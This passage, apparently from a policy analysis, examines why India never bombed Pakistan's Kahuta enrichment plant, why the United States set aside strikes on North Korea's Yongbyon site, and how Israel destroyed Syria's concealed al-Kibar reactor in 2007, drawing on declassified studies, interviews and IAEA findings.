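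Fuhrmann adds that her son Rajiv Gandhi also sought a joint operation in 1986 and 1987. Israel was reportedly still interested then. A 1987 news story, *Pakistan reactor was bomb target*, quoted analysts who thought that India could not bomb accurately enough to destroy the plant but that Israel could. Like much of the coverage, it mistakenly called Kahuta a reactor. The mistake matters because Kahuta was much less dangerous to bomb than a reactor would have been.

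### Fallout favored Pakistan

A centrifuge plant holds uranium that has never been inside a reactor, so it contains none of the intensely radioactive products of fission. The US agencies expected no dangerous radioactive release from bombing Kahuta. Bombing Pakistan's power reactor at Karachi could have caused such a release. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory studied an attack on that reactor for the State Department, and Martin (1981) reported the results in *Consequences of a Bomb Attack on a Nuclear Reactor*.

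Livermore's worst-case scenario assumed that the reactor would be running near full power, 2,000-pound bombs would open a hole of at least one square meter in its containment, every cooling and safety system would fail, and a sixth of its radioactive iodine would escape. That is about 20 times as much iodine as the Windscale accident in Britain released. People up to 25 kilometers downwind would inhale a dose of 10 to 20 rem, and Karachi was 20 kilometers from the reactor.

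| Additional thyroid cancers in Karachi | Chance, in Livermore's worst case |
|---|---|
| 10 | 70% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 30% |
| 20,000 | 10% |

The chances add up to more than 100 percent, so each is presumably the chance of at least that many cancers. Doctors would expect about one in ten of these cancers to be fatal, which implies about 20 deaths in the middle of the range and 2,000 in the last row. The study covered only iodine, so the full toll could have been higher. The briefer expected Pakistan to publish a much larger figure. He thought fear of fallout might steer India away from Karachi and toward softer targets such as Kahuta.

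Fallout was therefore no reason to spare Kahuta, but it made Pakistan's threat against Trombay more serious. India had a research reactor there that could supply plutonium for weapons, next to Bombay, a city of about eight million people. Bombing that reactor would have released less iodine than bombing Karachi's, because iodine builds up roughly in proportion to a reactor's power and Trombay's had about a tenth as much. Even so, a raid on Kahuta would have spread little radiation, while Pakistan's retaliation might have contaminated Bombay. Shamim remembered telling Zia that "we will inflict more damage to them than they can do to us."

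### Why India held back

Air defense seems to have been a minor reason India did not attack. The State Department's *Indian-Pakistani Views on a Nuclear Weapons Option and Potential Repercussions* (1981) argued that India's military could not promise Gandhi that it would destroy Pakistan's "well-defended" sites. But the Indian Air Force thought it could destroy them, and US intelligence agencies wrote three months later that India's ability to carry out the attack was not in question. India would probably have lost some aircraft to Pakistan's defenses.

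There is better evidence that India feared retaliation against its own nuclear sites. US agencies reported in 1981 that top Indian defense and foreign ministry officials worried about such attacks, and that existing air defenses could not adequately stop F-16s. That report came long before Shamim's memoirs, so the evidence does not depend on Pakistani recollections. Pakistan also made sure that India heard the threat. Shamim says he briefed newspaper editors and asked an official, Munir Hussain, to pass the warning to his Indian counterpart at a conference. The conference story closely resembles the one about Munir Ahmed Khan and Ramanna, and the two may be versions of the same conversation.

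However, the F-16s don't fully explain why India did not attack. India had a plan by July 1981, 18 months before the first F-16s arrived. An Indian defense official was reportedly considering starting a confrontation before they came, much as an attacker might rush to bomb a site before its owner can bury it. The US agencies thought that the sale could push Gandhi to attack if Indian alarm about it grew over the next two or three months. She did not attack before the aircraft arrived, so something else must have restrained her in 1981 and 1982.

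Fear of a general war is the most likely reason Kahuta was never bombed. The air force study, the 1981 estimate and the 1984 CIA warning all predicted one, or at least rapid escalation. India would probably have won, but the US agencies thought Washington might then have to choose between intervening and letting Pakistan, its partner, lose. They also mentioned the risk that Muslim countries would impose an oil embargo, and State Department analysts expected a strike to antagonize China. Fuhrmann quotes an Indian fear that "the international community would condemn us."

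India could also build its own nuclear weapons instead of attacking. The US agencies argued that the decision would depend on whether Gandhi was willing to do so. If she was, India could wait until Pakistan was nearly able to deploy a bomb, and bombing Kahuta would become less attractive. The agencies thought India would ultimately choose to build a superior nuclear force, as it eventually tried to do. Retaliation against Trombay would have damaged that option, so the threat was more serious than the loss of a research center.

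The effect of US pressure is harder to judge. American aid to the Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army went through Pakistan, and Burr's documents show that Afghanistan took priority over Pakistan's nuclear program. In September 1984 the administration drafted an offer to help deter an Indian strike if Pakistan moved toward international safeguards on its nuclear sites, but Burr does not know whether anyone delivered it. The reported State Department warning to India comes from Levy and Scott-Clark. The most certain way the US helped protect Kahuta was by selling Pakistan the aircraft with which Pakistan threatened Trombay.

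### A promise not to attack

On December 31, 1988, India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. It came into force in January 1991 and covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of significant quantities of radioactive material. Every January 1, each side gives the other a list of its installations and their locations. Nobody inspects the sites, and NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that each government has questioned whether the other's list is complete. India has proposed extending the ban to civilian and economic targets, and Pakistan has refused.

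The agreement appears to have held in the fighting of May 2025. On May 10 India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, about 25 kilometers from Kahuta. Rumors spread that India had also hit Kirana Hills, a site that outsiders have long linked to Pakistan's nuclear weapons, near another of the bases. The Indian Air Force denied hitting it, and the IAEA said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation. The IAEA's finding rules out a serious release but not a strike on an empty tunnel. The lists of sites the agreement covers are secret, so nobody outside the two governments knows whether Kirana Hills is on them. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reported that the governments exchanged lists on January 1, 2026, for the 35th year in a row.

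By then both countries had nuclear weapons, which would have been reason enough to leave such sites alone. The agreement may still have helped, since planners knew from it which places to avoid. Pakistan has kept building at Kahuta, where satellites can see the work. *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program*, by Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, uses commercial satellite images to identify what is probably a large new centrifuge plant there.

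### How much the defenses mattered

Kahuta's defenses did little to reduce the expected benefit of an Indian strike, since American analysts predicted in both 1981 and 1984 that one would delay Pakistan's nuclear program by several years. The main difference from Osirak was that Pakistan, unlike Iraq, was free to fight back and could bomb its attacker's reactors. India therefore held back mainly because it feared retaliation. Until Pakistan's F-16s arrived, the fear of general war probably mattered more than the threat to the reactors at Trombay. Physical protection contributed little beyond making a raid riskier.

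Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found no general tendency for fear of military retaliation to deter attacks on nuclear programs. But they also counted strikes that states considered and never carried out, which would include a raid abandoned for fear of reprisal. Fear of retaliation may therefore still have stopped some states that had considered a strike, as it seems to have stopped India.

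Israel had less reason than India to fear reprisals. Its reactor at Dimona was roughly 2,500 kilometers from even the western edge of Pakistan, far beyond the combat range of Pakistan's F-16s. *The vital role played by the PAF to defend our nuclear instalations*, a post on the forum DefenceTalk, nevertheless claims that Pakistan threatened the reactor. But by most accounts Israel needed Indian airfields to attack Kahuta, so India's fear of reprisals protected the plant from Israel as well.

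## Yongbyon and North Korea's tunnels: why no strike came

North Korea's main nuclear site, at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, was as exposed as Osirak or Kahuta. In 1994 the United States had a plan to bomb it and expected the raid to succeed. No strike came then or later, and North Korea went on to test six nuclear weapons. Officials set the 1994 plan aside because of what North Korea's army could do to South Korea. The country's famous tunnels were not the reason, since the buildings the United States planned to bomb were above ground.

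### The plan to bomb Yongbyon

North Korea built a small reactor at Yongbyon in the 1980s. It ran on natural uranium, so it made plutonium without the additions that Iraq would have needed at Osirak. According to a retired CIA analyst, the agency recognized in 1984 that the reactor could produce plutonium. By 1994 the reactor had been running for years, there was a plant nearby to reprocess its fuel, and North Korea was building larger reactors.

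Fuhrmann writes that South Korea seriously considered a raid as early as 1991, before the crisis began. The United States was less interested then. Wampler (2017), in *Engaging North Korea*, reports that Dick Cheney, then the US defense secretary, had ruled out discussing "military measures."

The crisis began when IAEA inspectors found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants and asked for special inspections. In response, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 1994 it moved to take the spent fuel out of the reactor and kept inspectors from monitoring it. The fuel rods held enough plutonium for five or six bombs.

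Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defense when the strike was planned, described the plan in Frontline's 2003 interview *Ashton Carter*. Planners worked out where a precision bomb would have to land to destroy each building at Yongbyon, including the reactor, the fuel fabrication plant, the reprocessing plant and the unfinished reactors. They wanted to set the program back many years. The plan called for cruise missiles and F-117 stealth fighters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017). Carter thought that ordinary tactical aircraft or long-range bombers could also have done the job.

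Unlike the Osirak reactor in 1981, Yongbyon's was already radioactive, and its core contained graphite, which can burn, as it did at Chernobyl. Ashton Carter said planners were nevertheless "very confident" they could destroy the reactor and entomb the plutonium without sending a radioactive plume downwind. He did not explain how, and nobody has tested the claim on a reactor of this kind.

The unfinished reactors probably mattered more than the working one. The working reactor produced about 25 megawatts of heat. At roughly a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, it would make 7.5 kilograms in 300 days, or enough for about one bomb a year. Ashton Carter estimated in 2003 that without a freeze North Korea would by then have had "several tens" of weapons, which would have required the larger, unfinished reactors to be running. Those reactors held no radioactive fuel yet, so attackers could have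 bombed them without risking fallout.

### What North Korea could do to Seoul

William Perry, the defense secretary, was as sure as Ashton Carter that the raid would work. "There was no question that it could be done," he says in Frontline's *William Perry*, another interview from 2003. He set the plan aside because he thought North Korea would quite likely respond with military action, possibly by invading South Korea. North Korea had about a million soldiers and thousands of guns within range of Seoul.

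Estimates of what a war would cost vary widely. An Associated Press story carried by iNFOnews cites figures from the journalist Don Oberdorfer, and the Washington Examiner's *The time a US president considered bombing a nuclear facility* gives a total from Pentagon planners. The Congressional Research Service's *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge* (2017) and the US Defense Intelligence Agency's 2021 report *North Korea* each give a later estimate.

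| Source | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ashton Carter, on 1994 | Deaths in a full war, soldiers and civilians on all sides | "Many, many tens of thousands" |
| Oberdorfer, on 1994 | Military casualties in the first three months | 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean |
| Pentagon planners, on 1994 | Military and civilian casualties on both sides | Up to 1 million |
| Congressional Research Service, 2017 | Deaths in the first days, without nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | 30,000 to 300,000 |
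| Defense Intelligence Agency, 2021 | Casualties from a short, intense artillery attack | Thousands |

The figures are hard to compare because casualties include the wounded and most estimates assume a full war. None predicts how North Korea would have responded to a raid on a single site. South Korea's defense minister, Rhee Byong Tae, did not distinguish between a raid and a full war. According to a cable published by the National Security Archive (2014), he told Perry in April 1994, "If there is another war, the country will be totally wiped out."

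Perry and Ashton Carter differed mainly on whether North Korea would have retaliated. Ashton Carter wanted to warn its leaders that attacking the South would end their regime, then leave them to decide how to respond to the raid. He admitted that nobody could promise the president they would choose sensibly, but he thought the risk worth taking to keep North Korea from getting the bomb. Perry also thought the regime cared mostly about its own survival, but he told the Los Angeles Times in 2017 that it would still hit back with conventional weapons and might take desperate measures if it began to lose the war.

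Even uncertain retaliation could be a strong reason not to strike. A one in five chance of a war that killed 50,000 people means 10,000 expected deaths, whereas the raid on Osirak killed 11. North Korea could also have struck South Korea's nuclear power plants, much as Pakistan threatened Trombay, but Perry and Ashton Carter both talked about an attack on South Korea itself.

Perry had concluded that more troops in South Korea would greatly reduce casualties if the North invaded. But sending them before a strike would have taken weeks and warned North Korea that something was coming, so the United States could not easily have both a surprise raid and a well-defended Seoul.

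### How the crisis ended

After setting aside the strike plan, Washington turned to sanctions. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war and threatened to turn Seoul into a "sea of flames." Perry advised President Bill Clinton to send more troops before imposing sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, Clinton decided on June 16, 1994, to send substantial reinforcements, which was likely to make North Korea mobilize and risked a war neither side intended.

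Perry and Ashton Carter later wrote that they had spent much of the first half of 1994 preparing for war, according to Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*. They had prepared plans to strike the nuclear sites and to mobilize hundreds of thousands of American troops for the war that would probably follow. But Perry had told Rhee at their April meeting, "We will not initiate war." By June, a North Korean reaction to sanctions or troop movements was probably more likely to start a war than an American raid, since Perry had already ranked the raid last among the options.

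While Perry was briefing Clinton on the reinforcements, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, had offered to stop work at Yongbyon if the United States provided a light-water reactor, a type less suited to making weapons material. Carter also announced the offer on CNN, which made it very hard for Clinton to order a strike.

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze all activity at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors stayed there to verify the freeze. The United States, Japan and South Korea promised two light-water reactors, and heavy fuel oil to replace the lost electricity until the reactors were running. North Korea was to dismantle Yongbyon once construction of the new reactors had reached a certain stage.

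The freeze delayed North Korea's plutonium program by about eight years without a war. It is hard to say whether a raid would have delayed it longer, since nobody knows how fast North Korea could have rebuilt. North Korea never finished the larger reactors. But the freeze left the fuel rods and the reprocessing plant in place and did not stop North Korea from starting to enrich uranium.

The deal broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped sending fuel oil. By March 2003 North Korea had moved the fuel rods and was restarting the reactor. Yongbyon was still exposed and North Korea had not yet tested a bomb, so an attacker had much the same opportunity as in 1994. According to Sydney Seiler's *Preemptive Strikes, Deterrence, and Denuclearization* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025), President George W. Bush considered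 force in 2002 and rejected it. The United States was then preparing to invade Iraq, which may have mattered as much to his decision as the danger to Seoul. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Thousands of tunnels

Nobody outside North Korea knows how many tunnels it has dug. Jacob Bogle, who maps the country from satellite images, wrote in *The Largest Underground Sites in North Korea* (2022) that more than 2,500 underground sites had been verified through public sources. Other estimates, which include civilian sites, go as high as 14,000. Most of the verified sites are artillery positions, factories, stores, air bases and missile bases. The nuclear test site at Punggye-ri is also underground.

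The US Defense Intelligence Agency has called North Korea's tunnel network the largest and most fortified in the world and says it was designed to withstand American bunker-busting bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. North Korea also uses geography. CSIS's *Undeclared North Korea* describes a missile base at Hoejung-ni, with two underground facilities, that is 338 kilometers from South Korea and only 25 from China. An attacker there would have to consider China's reaction as well as how to reach the underground facilities.

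North Korea builds so much underground that a new tunnel is weak evidence of a nuclear program. C. Kenneth Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, made this point about a site that alarmed Washington in 1998. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, he blamed the alarm on leaks by intelligence officials who wanted to influence policy, and argued that the United States should ask to inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

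### Kumchang-ri

The site was at Kumchang-ri, in the northwest, where satellite images had shown a large excavation. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that some analysts judged from the amount of soil removed that the tunnels could hold a reactor or a reprocessing plant. They suspected that nearby dams and a pipeline were part of a cooling system, which was a reasonable inference because reactors give off a lot of heat.

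North Korea first said that it used the site to store food, and demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999 it dropped the demand. The United States agreed to help it grow potatoes and continued to send food. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States insisted that the food aid was purely humanitarian, but NTI treats it as a substitute for the fee and values it at about $300 million.

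Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site that May. They measured and filmed the tunnels and chose their own route and pace. The State Department's account, in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), says that almost all the tunnels were still bare rock and that there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The inspectors concluded that it was not a nuclear site. The U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found it unchanged a year later.

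The visits could show what was in the tunnels more easily than what North Korea had meant to put there. After the first visit, the State Department's spokesman said construction had not reached the stage at which relevant equipment would have arrived, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). North Korea might have planned a reactor and dropped the plan when satellites found the site. Some analysts still list Kumchang-ri among the places where North Korea might hide centrifuges.

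If the United States had bombed Kumchang-ri in 1998, it would have risked a war to destroy an empty tunnel. Inspection was a much better option, but it was slow and expensive. If every visit cost $300 million worth of food, checking just 25 of the 2,500 known sites would cost $7.5 billion. North Korea would also have to agree to each visit, and it could refuse at the sites that mattered.

### Enrichment in more than one place

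By 1999 American intelligence agencies had also seen signs that North Korea was interested in enriching uranium. Ashton Carter told Frontline in 2003 that the uranium program would not lead to bombs for many months and that plutonium was the more urgent danger. A centrifuge plant needs no river or cooling tower, so the clues that drew attention to Kumchang-ri would not have helped to find one.

In November 2010 North Korea showed a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges to visiting American scientists, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The hall was above ground at Yongbyon, in the fuel fabrication complex that American planners had meant to bomb in 1994. Outside experts doubted that this was North Korea's first attempt, because the equipment was too advanced and the construction had been too quick, and they inferred that engineers had already practiced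 somewhere else.

In 2018 analysts publicly identified a second suspected plant at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang. It is also above ground. A raid that destroyed both Yongbyon and Kangson might stop North Korea from making more bomb material, unless it has other plants. Analysts have named a mountain site at Hagap as a possible one, but there is little public evidence for it.

In 1994 North Korea's whole program depended on Yongbyon, so a raid there could have halted it. By 2010 a raid could still have stopped plutonium production, but any hidden centrifuges would have kept running and the finished weapons would have survived. The attacker could expect to delay the program for less time and would still face the same artillery near Seoul. North Korea got much of this protection from having more than one site and keeping outsiders uncertain about the others. The plants that outsiders have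 identified are no better hardened than Yongbyon was in 1994.

### The debate of 2017 and 2018

In July 2017 North Korea tested missiles that could apparently reach the United States. That November the Congressional Research Service set out seven military options, ranging from withdrawing American troops to overthrowing the regime. Two were strikes, one on long-range missile facilities and launch pads and the other on nuclear facilities.

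Two members of Congress asked the Pentagon about the consequences of a war with North Korea. Rear Admiral Michael Dumont answered that only a ground invasion could find and destroy all of the nuclear program "with complete certainty," as The Irish Times' *Ground invasion only way to destroy N Korea’s nuclear weapons* reported. He also wrote that some of the weapons sites were deeply buried, according to Global News' *What the U.S. military says could happen in a conflict*. A strike meant only to delay a program does not have to meet so strict a standard. The 1994 plan would also have fallen short of it, since nobody could rule out that North Korea had already hidden some plutonium.

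The standard makes more sense for a country that already has nuclear weapons, because even one surviving weapon could destroy a city. Suppose North Korea had 50 warheads, American planners knew where all of them were, and each had a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all would be only about 8 percent, and on average two or three would survive. Tunnels lower the chance of destroying each warhead and make the warheads harder to locate.

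Some officials were reportedly considering a much smaller strike, which the press called a "bloody nose." It would have hit one target, such as a launch site, to show Kim Jong Un that the United States was serious. Tunnels offer little protection against such a strike, since the attacker can choose an exposed target. Its success would have depended on how Kim reacted. Victor Cha, a former White House official whom the Trump administration had considered for ambassador to Seoul, opposed the idea in the Washington Post in January 2018. He asked how people could believe both that Kim could not be deterred from using his weapons and that a strike would deter him from hitting back.

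Supporters of a limited strike could answer that a regime intent on survival has every reason to absorb it without escalating, which is close to what Ashton Carter argued about 1994. The Cato Institute warned that Kim might mistake even a limited attack for the start of an attempt to overthrow him, which would give him a reason to use his weapons before he lost them. The attacker cannot reliably prove that it will stop at one target, so a small strike is probably more dangerous than its size suggests.

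The United States and South Korea also had different things at stake. North Korea's new missiles could reach American cities, which made a strike more valuable to Washington than before. South Koreans had lived under the threat of North Korean artillery for decades. The Congressional Research Service observed that nuclear weapons changed their situation less, and that most South Koreans opposed a strike. They would have suffered most of the retaliation for a smaller gain.

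Talks replaced the debate in 2018, when Donald Trump met Kim in Singapore. At their second meeting, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to close Yongbyon in exchange for sanctions relief. Trump turned him down, partly because North Korea had enrichment sites elsewhere. Those sites made closing Yongbyon less valuable to the United States, just as they had made bombing it less useful.

### Yongbyon and Kangson in 2025 and 2026

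North Korea has continued to build in the open. In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency was watching the construction of a building at Yongbyon that resembled the plant at Kangson. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *North Korea's Military Capabilities*, updated in 2026, the country could have enough material for more than 100 nuclear weapons.

That same June, American B-2 bombers attacked Iran's underground enrichment plant with the GBU-57, the first use of the bomb in combat. Seiler thinks Kim will have concluded that Iran was bombed because it had no nuclear weapons. He points out that B-2s have flown to Korea many times, so Kim already knew they could reach him. He doubts that either Washington or Seoul would consider a similar attack on North Korea. If he is right, better bombs will make little difference, because North Korea's most important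 plants were never too deep to hit.

### The guns came first

The order of events is fairly clear. In 1994 North Korea had one main site, above ground, that the United States knew about and wanted to destroy. Officials believed a strike could set the program back by many years, but the defense secretary held back because he feared a war. He had given this reason in outline by that April, so the explanation does not rest only on his later recollections. Fuhrmann gives the same reason. In later years the tunnels and hidden centrifuges made a strike less useful, and the warheads made retaliation more frightening, but North Korea had already avoided attack without them when a strike was most promising.

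Seiler attributes American restraint in 1994, 2002 and 2017 to fear of escalation and doubt that force would stop North Korea from pursuing the bomb. That doubt fits 2017 well but 1994 less well, since Perry and Ashton Carter both expected the raid to seriously damage the program.

Tunnels may still have mattered in 1994 by protecting North Korea's artillery. Bogle's list of underground sites begins with artillery, and the Congressional Research Service reports that hardened positions near the border probably protect guns, supplies and chemical munitions. If the guns had all been in the open, American and South Korean aircraft might have destroyed many of them before they could do much damage to Seoul. North Korea gained more in 1994 from hardening its means of retaliation than it would have gained from burying the reactor, although it is hard to know how much it had hardened by then.

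Few countries could copy this. North Korea's army is within artillery range of the Seoul region, which has about 23 million people, and the attacker would have been the United States, South Korea's ally. Even then, fear of retaliation prevented a strike partly because the people deciding were cautious. Ashton Carter looked at the same estimates as Perry and would have accepted the risk. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that North Korea had helped Syria build, even though Syrian missiles could reach Israeli cities.

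## Al-Kibar: a disguised reactor destroyed in 2007

North Korea helped Syria build a reactor in a canyon beside the Euphrates, near the town of al-Kibar in the eastern desert. Work began in about 2001 under President Bashar al-Assad, who never declared the reactor to the IAEA. Israeli aircraft bombed it on September 6, 2007, when it was nearly complete. Osirak and Yongbyon were widely known, and India found out about Kahuta within three years. Al-Kibar is a better test of concealment than those sites because Syria gave the reactor almost no other protection.

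### A second Yongbyon

The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes a reactor that used graphite to slow its neutrons and carbon dioxide to carry away heat, and was designed to run on natural uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) estimated its power at 25 megawatts of heat or more, about the same as Yongbyon's, which implies roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. No power lines left the building, and Syria already had facilities better suited to research.

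Photographs from inside the building showed tubes for control rods and fuel arranged much as they were at Yongbyon. The officials said that only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the past 35 years. A reporter objected that the design came from Calder Hall, a British reactor, and had long been public, so Syria might not have needed North Korean help. But the officials also had evidence that senior Yongbyon staff had visited Syria several times before construction began, and a photograph taken in Syria of the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant with the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. They thought North Korea had helped Syria for cash.

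### Hiding the building

Syria's builders hid the cooling system, which usually reveals a reactor. Pipes ran up the canyon from the river to an underground tank, and another pipe was to return the warm water downstream. The builders also buried the high-voltage equipment. Once they had finished the reactor hall, whose outline looked like Yongbyon's, they covered it with thin outer walls and a light false roof. A mound of earth blocked the view from the canyon floor.

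Syria also restricted information about the project. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) reports that General Mohammed Suleiman, the Assad adviser who ran the project according to Israeli accounts, sent sensitive papers in sealed envelopes by motorcycle courier because he expected Israel to intercept electronic messages. Technicians received tasks only in their own specialties, so few of them could have worked out what the building was for.

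This kind of disguise makes it harder to protect a site in other ways. Missile batteries in an empty canyon would have shown analysts that the building was important, and tunneling into the hills would have left heaps of rock visible to satellites. Syria does not seem to have put air defenses at the site. The IAEA noted that a considerable part of the building was below ground, but that is also true of some other reactors of this type, and the bombs still brought down the reactor hall.

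Syria had other secret sites for making and storing fuel. But it had only one reactor, and the other sites could not produce plutonium without it.

### Six years of suspicion

By 2001 American intelligence agencies had noticed contacts between North Korean nuclear staff and senior Syrians, and in 2003 they judged that the contacts probably concerned nuclear work. They did not know where the work was taking place until 2005, when reports pointed to the Deir ez-Zor region. Analysts searched satellite images of the region and found a large building they could not identify. Its outside was already complete, and it looked much the same in the only good older images.

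Israel was slower to notice. Amos Yadlin, who headed its military intelligence in 2006, said in 2026 that Israel's knowledge of Syria's nuclear work had then been "5 or 6 out of 100." The breakthrough came in early March 2007. According to the journalist David Makovsky, whose account Al Majalla summarizes, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, while he was at an IAEA meeting. In less than an hour they took files from his computer, including photographs from inside the reactor building. Mossad's director showed the material to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on March 8.

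American officials had dozens of photographs of their own but would not say who had supplied them. They checked the photographs by matching windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite images. Someone had taken the pictures before the builders put up the false walls, so the walls did not hide the original building.

### Why Bush declined

Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. American intelligence agencies had given Bush four conclusions, and they were much surer of some than of others.

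| What the agencies told Bush | Confidence before the strike | What has emerged since |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | The IAEA confirmed this in 2026 |
| North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear work | High | US officials said North Korean help continued after the strike |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium | US confidence rose after the strike |
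| The reactor was for a weapons program | Low | The IAEA linked another site to planned reprocessing |

The agencies had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a warhead. They still believed the reactor was for weapons, because they could see no other reason for Syria to take on the expense and political risk. One official explained that "low confidence" meant they had little direct evidence, not that they thought the conclusion was probably wrong. Another said they separated evidence from assessment because of lessons learned, probably referring to Iraq, which the United States had invaded in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist.

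Bush decided against a strike. His officials had considered using diplomacy and the threat of force to make Syria dismantle the reactor or permanently disable it before it started operating. Makovsky writes that Washington wanted to expose the project publicly. That would have given up surprise and given Syria time to bring in air defenses or rush to start the reactor. Olmert thought diplomatic pressure would not be enough. American officials said that Israel had neither asked for nor received US approval, and that the United States had shared intelligence but had not helped with targeting.

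Bush and Olmert agreed that the discovery was serious. But Israel regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence, so delaying the Syrian program by a year mattered more to Israel than to the United States. Israel could therefore justify a strike on weaker evidence of Syria's intentions.

### The strike and the silence

Yadlin said Israel estimated it had about two months before the reactor began operating. In early August the Syrians finished the outside of the pump house and the pipeline. American analysts then thought the Syrians could start the reactor at any time, though weeks or months of testing were likely. Israel struck about a month later, on the night of September 5 to 6. As at Osirak, the operators had not yet loaded fuel, so there was little danger of fallout.

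Israel did not acknowledge the raid until March 2018. The United States also kept quiet at first, but briefed 22 members of Congress in September and October 2007. Officials later said they feared that public confirmation would put Syria under great pressure to retaliate. Yadlin has said that Assad's likely response was one of the three main questions Israel's leaders had to answer before the strike.

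The silence also suited Assad, who could ignore the raid without looking weak as long as nobody contradicted his account. Admitting that Israel had destroyed a reactor would have meant admitting that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. When the United States published its evidence in April 2008, he said the building had been "a military site under construction," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*.

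It is hard to know how much the silence mattered. Syria was much weaker than Israel and might have held back anyway. It did not retaliate after the American disclosure either, or after Israeli commandos shot Suleiman at a beach resort that August, but by then the first shock had passed and Syria was holding indirect talks with Israel through Turkey.

By hiding the reactor, Syria had already given up the kind of deterrence that helped protect Kahuta, since it could hardly threaten to retaliate for an attack on a reactor it denied having.

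### What inspectors found

Within weeks Syrian crews were dismantling the ruins, often at night or under tarpaulins. On October 10 they blew up what was left of the building. By the end of the month they had covered the site with earth, and they later put up a new building on top. The demolition gave American analysts more evidence because it briefly exposed the concrete structures at the core, which matched the layout of a gas-cooled reactor.

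Assad allowed the IAEA to visit the site once, in June 2008. The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed natural uranium, as well as graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the IAEA considered unlikely. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It also regretted that nobody had given it the information in time and that force had been used before it could establish the facts. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the UN Security Council the next month, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor* (2011).

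Inspectors learned little more until 2024, when Assad's government let them take samples at three other sites they suspected were linked to the reactor. Assad fell that December, and the new government gave inspectors wider access. Shetty (2025) reports that samples from one of the three sites contained many uranium particles, some consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel.

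On July 17, 2026, Syria told the IAEA about a previously undeclared site. Liechtenstein (2026), *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, quotes IAEA chief Grossi as saying that inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach the material hidden there. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in finished fuel rods, roughly one full load for a reactor the size of Yongbyon's. Murphy (2026), *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, reports that the IAEA confirmed the bombed building was a reactor and found that Syria had made the fuel itself.

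The IAEA also linked one of the three other sites to "planned reprocessing activities," according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). American agencies lacked this evidence in 2007, when they had low confidence in their belief about the reactor's purpose. That belief now looks better supported. Grossi called the reactor very efficient at producing material for weapons but said that intentions "cannot be judged." On September 9, 2026, the board took Syria's non-compliance off its agenda.

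Syria's secrecy about its other sites may have influenced the American decision. If the agencies had known in 2007 about the fuel plant and the reprocessing plans, they would probably have been more confident that Syria wanted weapons, and Bush would have had one less reason to decline.

### Why Syria did not rebuild

Nobody has found evidence that Syria tried to build another reactor. The civil war is enough to explain this from 2011 onward, and construction in Deir ez-Zor province would have been impossible after the Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured most of it in 2014. But the war cannot explain why there was no known attempt in the three and a half years between the strike and the start of the fighting.

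There are signs that Syria stopped well before the war. Its Atomic Energy Commission had been buying large quantities of barite, a mineral that builders add to concrete to block radiation. After the strike it asked the supplier to stop deliveries and left the rest of the order uncollected. Syria also kept the fuel rods but built nothing to use them in. Assad may have hoped to start again, but he may just have been unable to safely dispose of 55 tonnes of uranium without admitting where it came from.

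The strike probably ended the program because Syria had depended on North Korea for the reactor and could not replace it. A former director at Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre, a weapons research body, said that North Korea had supplied "the most important part of the expertise, design and technical assistance." Iraq had Jafar and other scientists who could start a new program after Osirak. Syria could make fuel, but there is no sign that it could design a reactor. It would also have had to build one while Israel and the United States were watching for it, and Israel had shown that it could get inside the project. Suleiman, who knew the most about the project, died in 2008.

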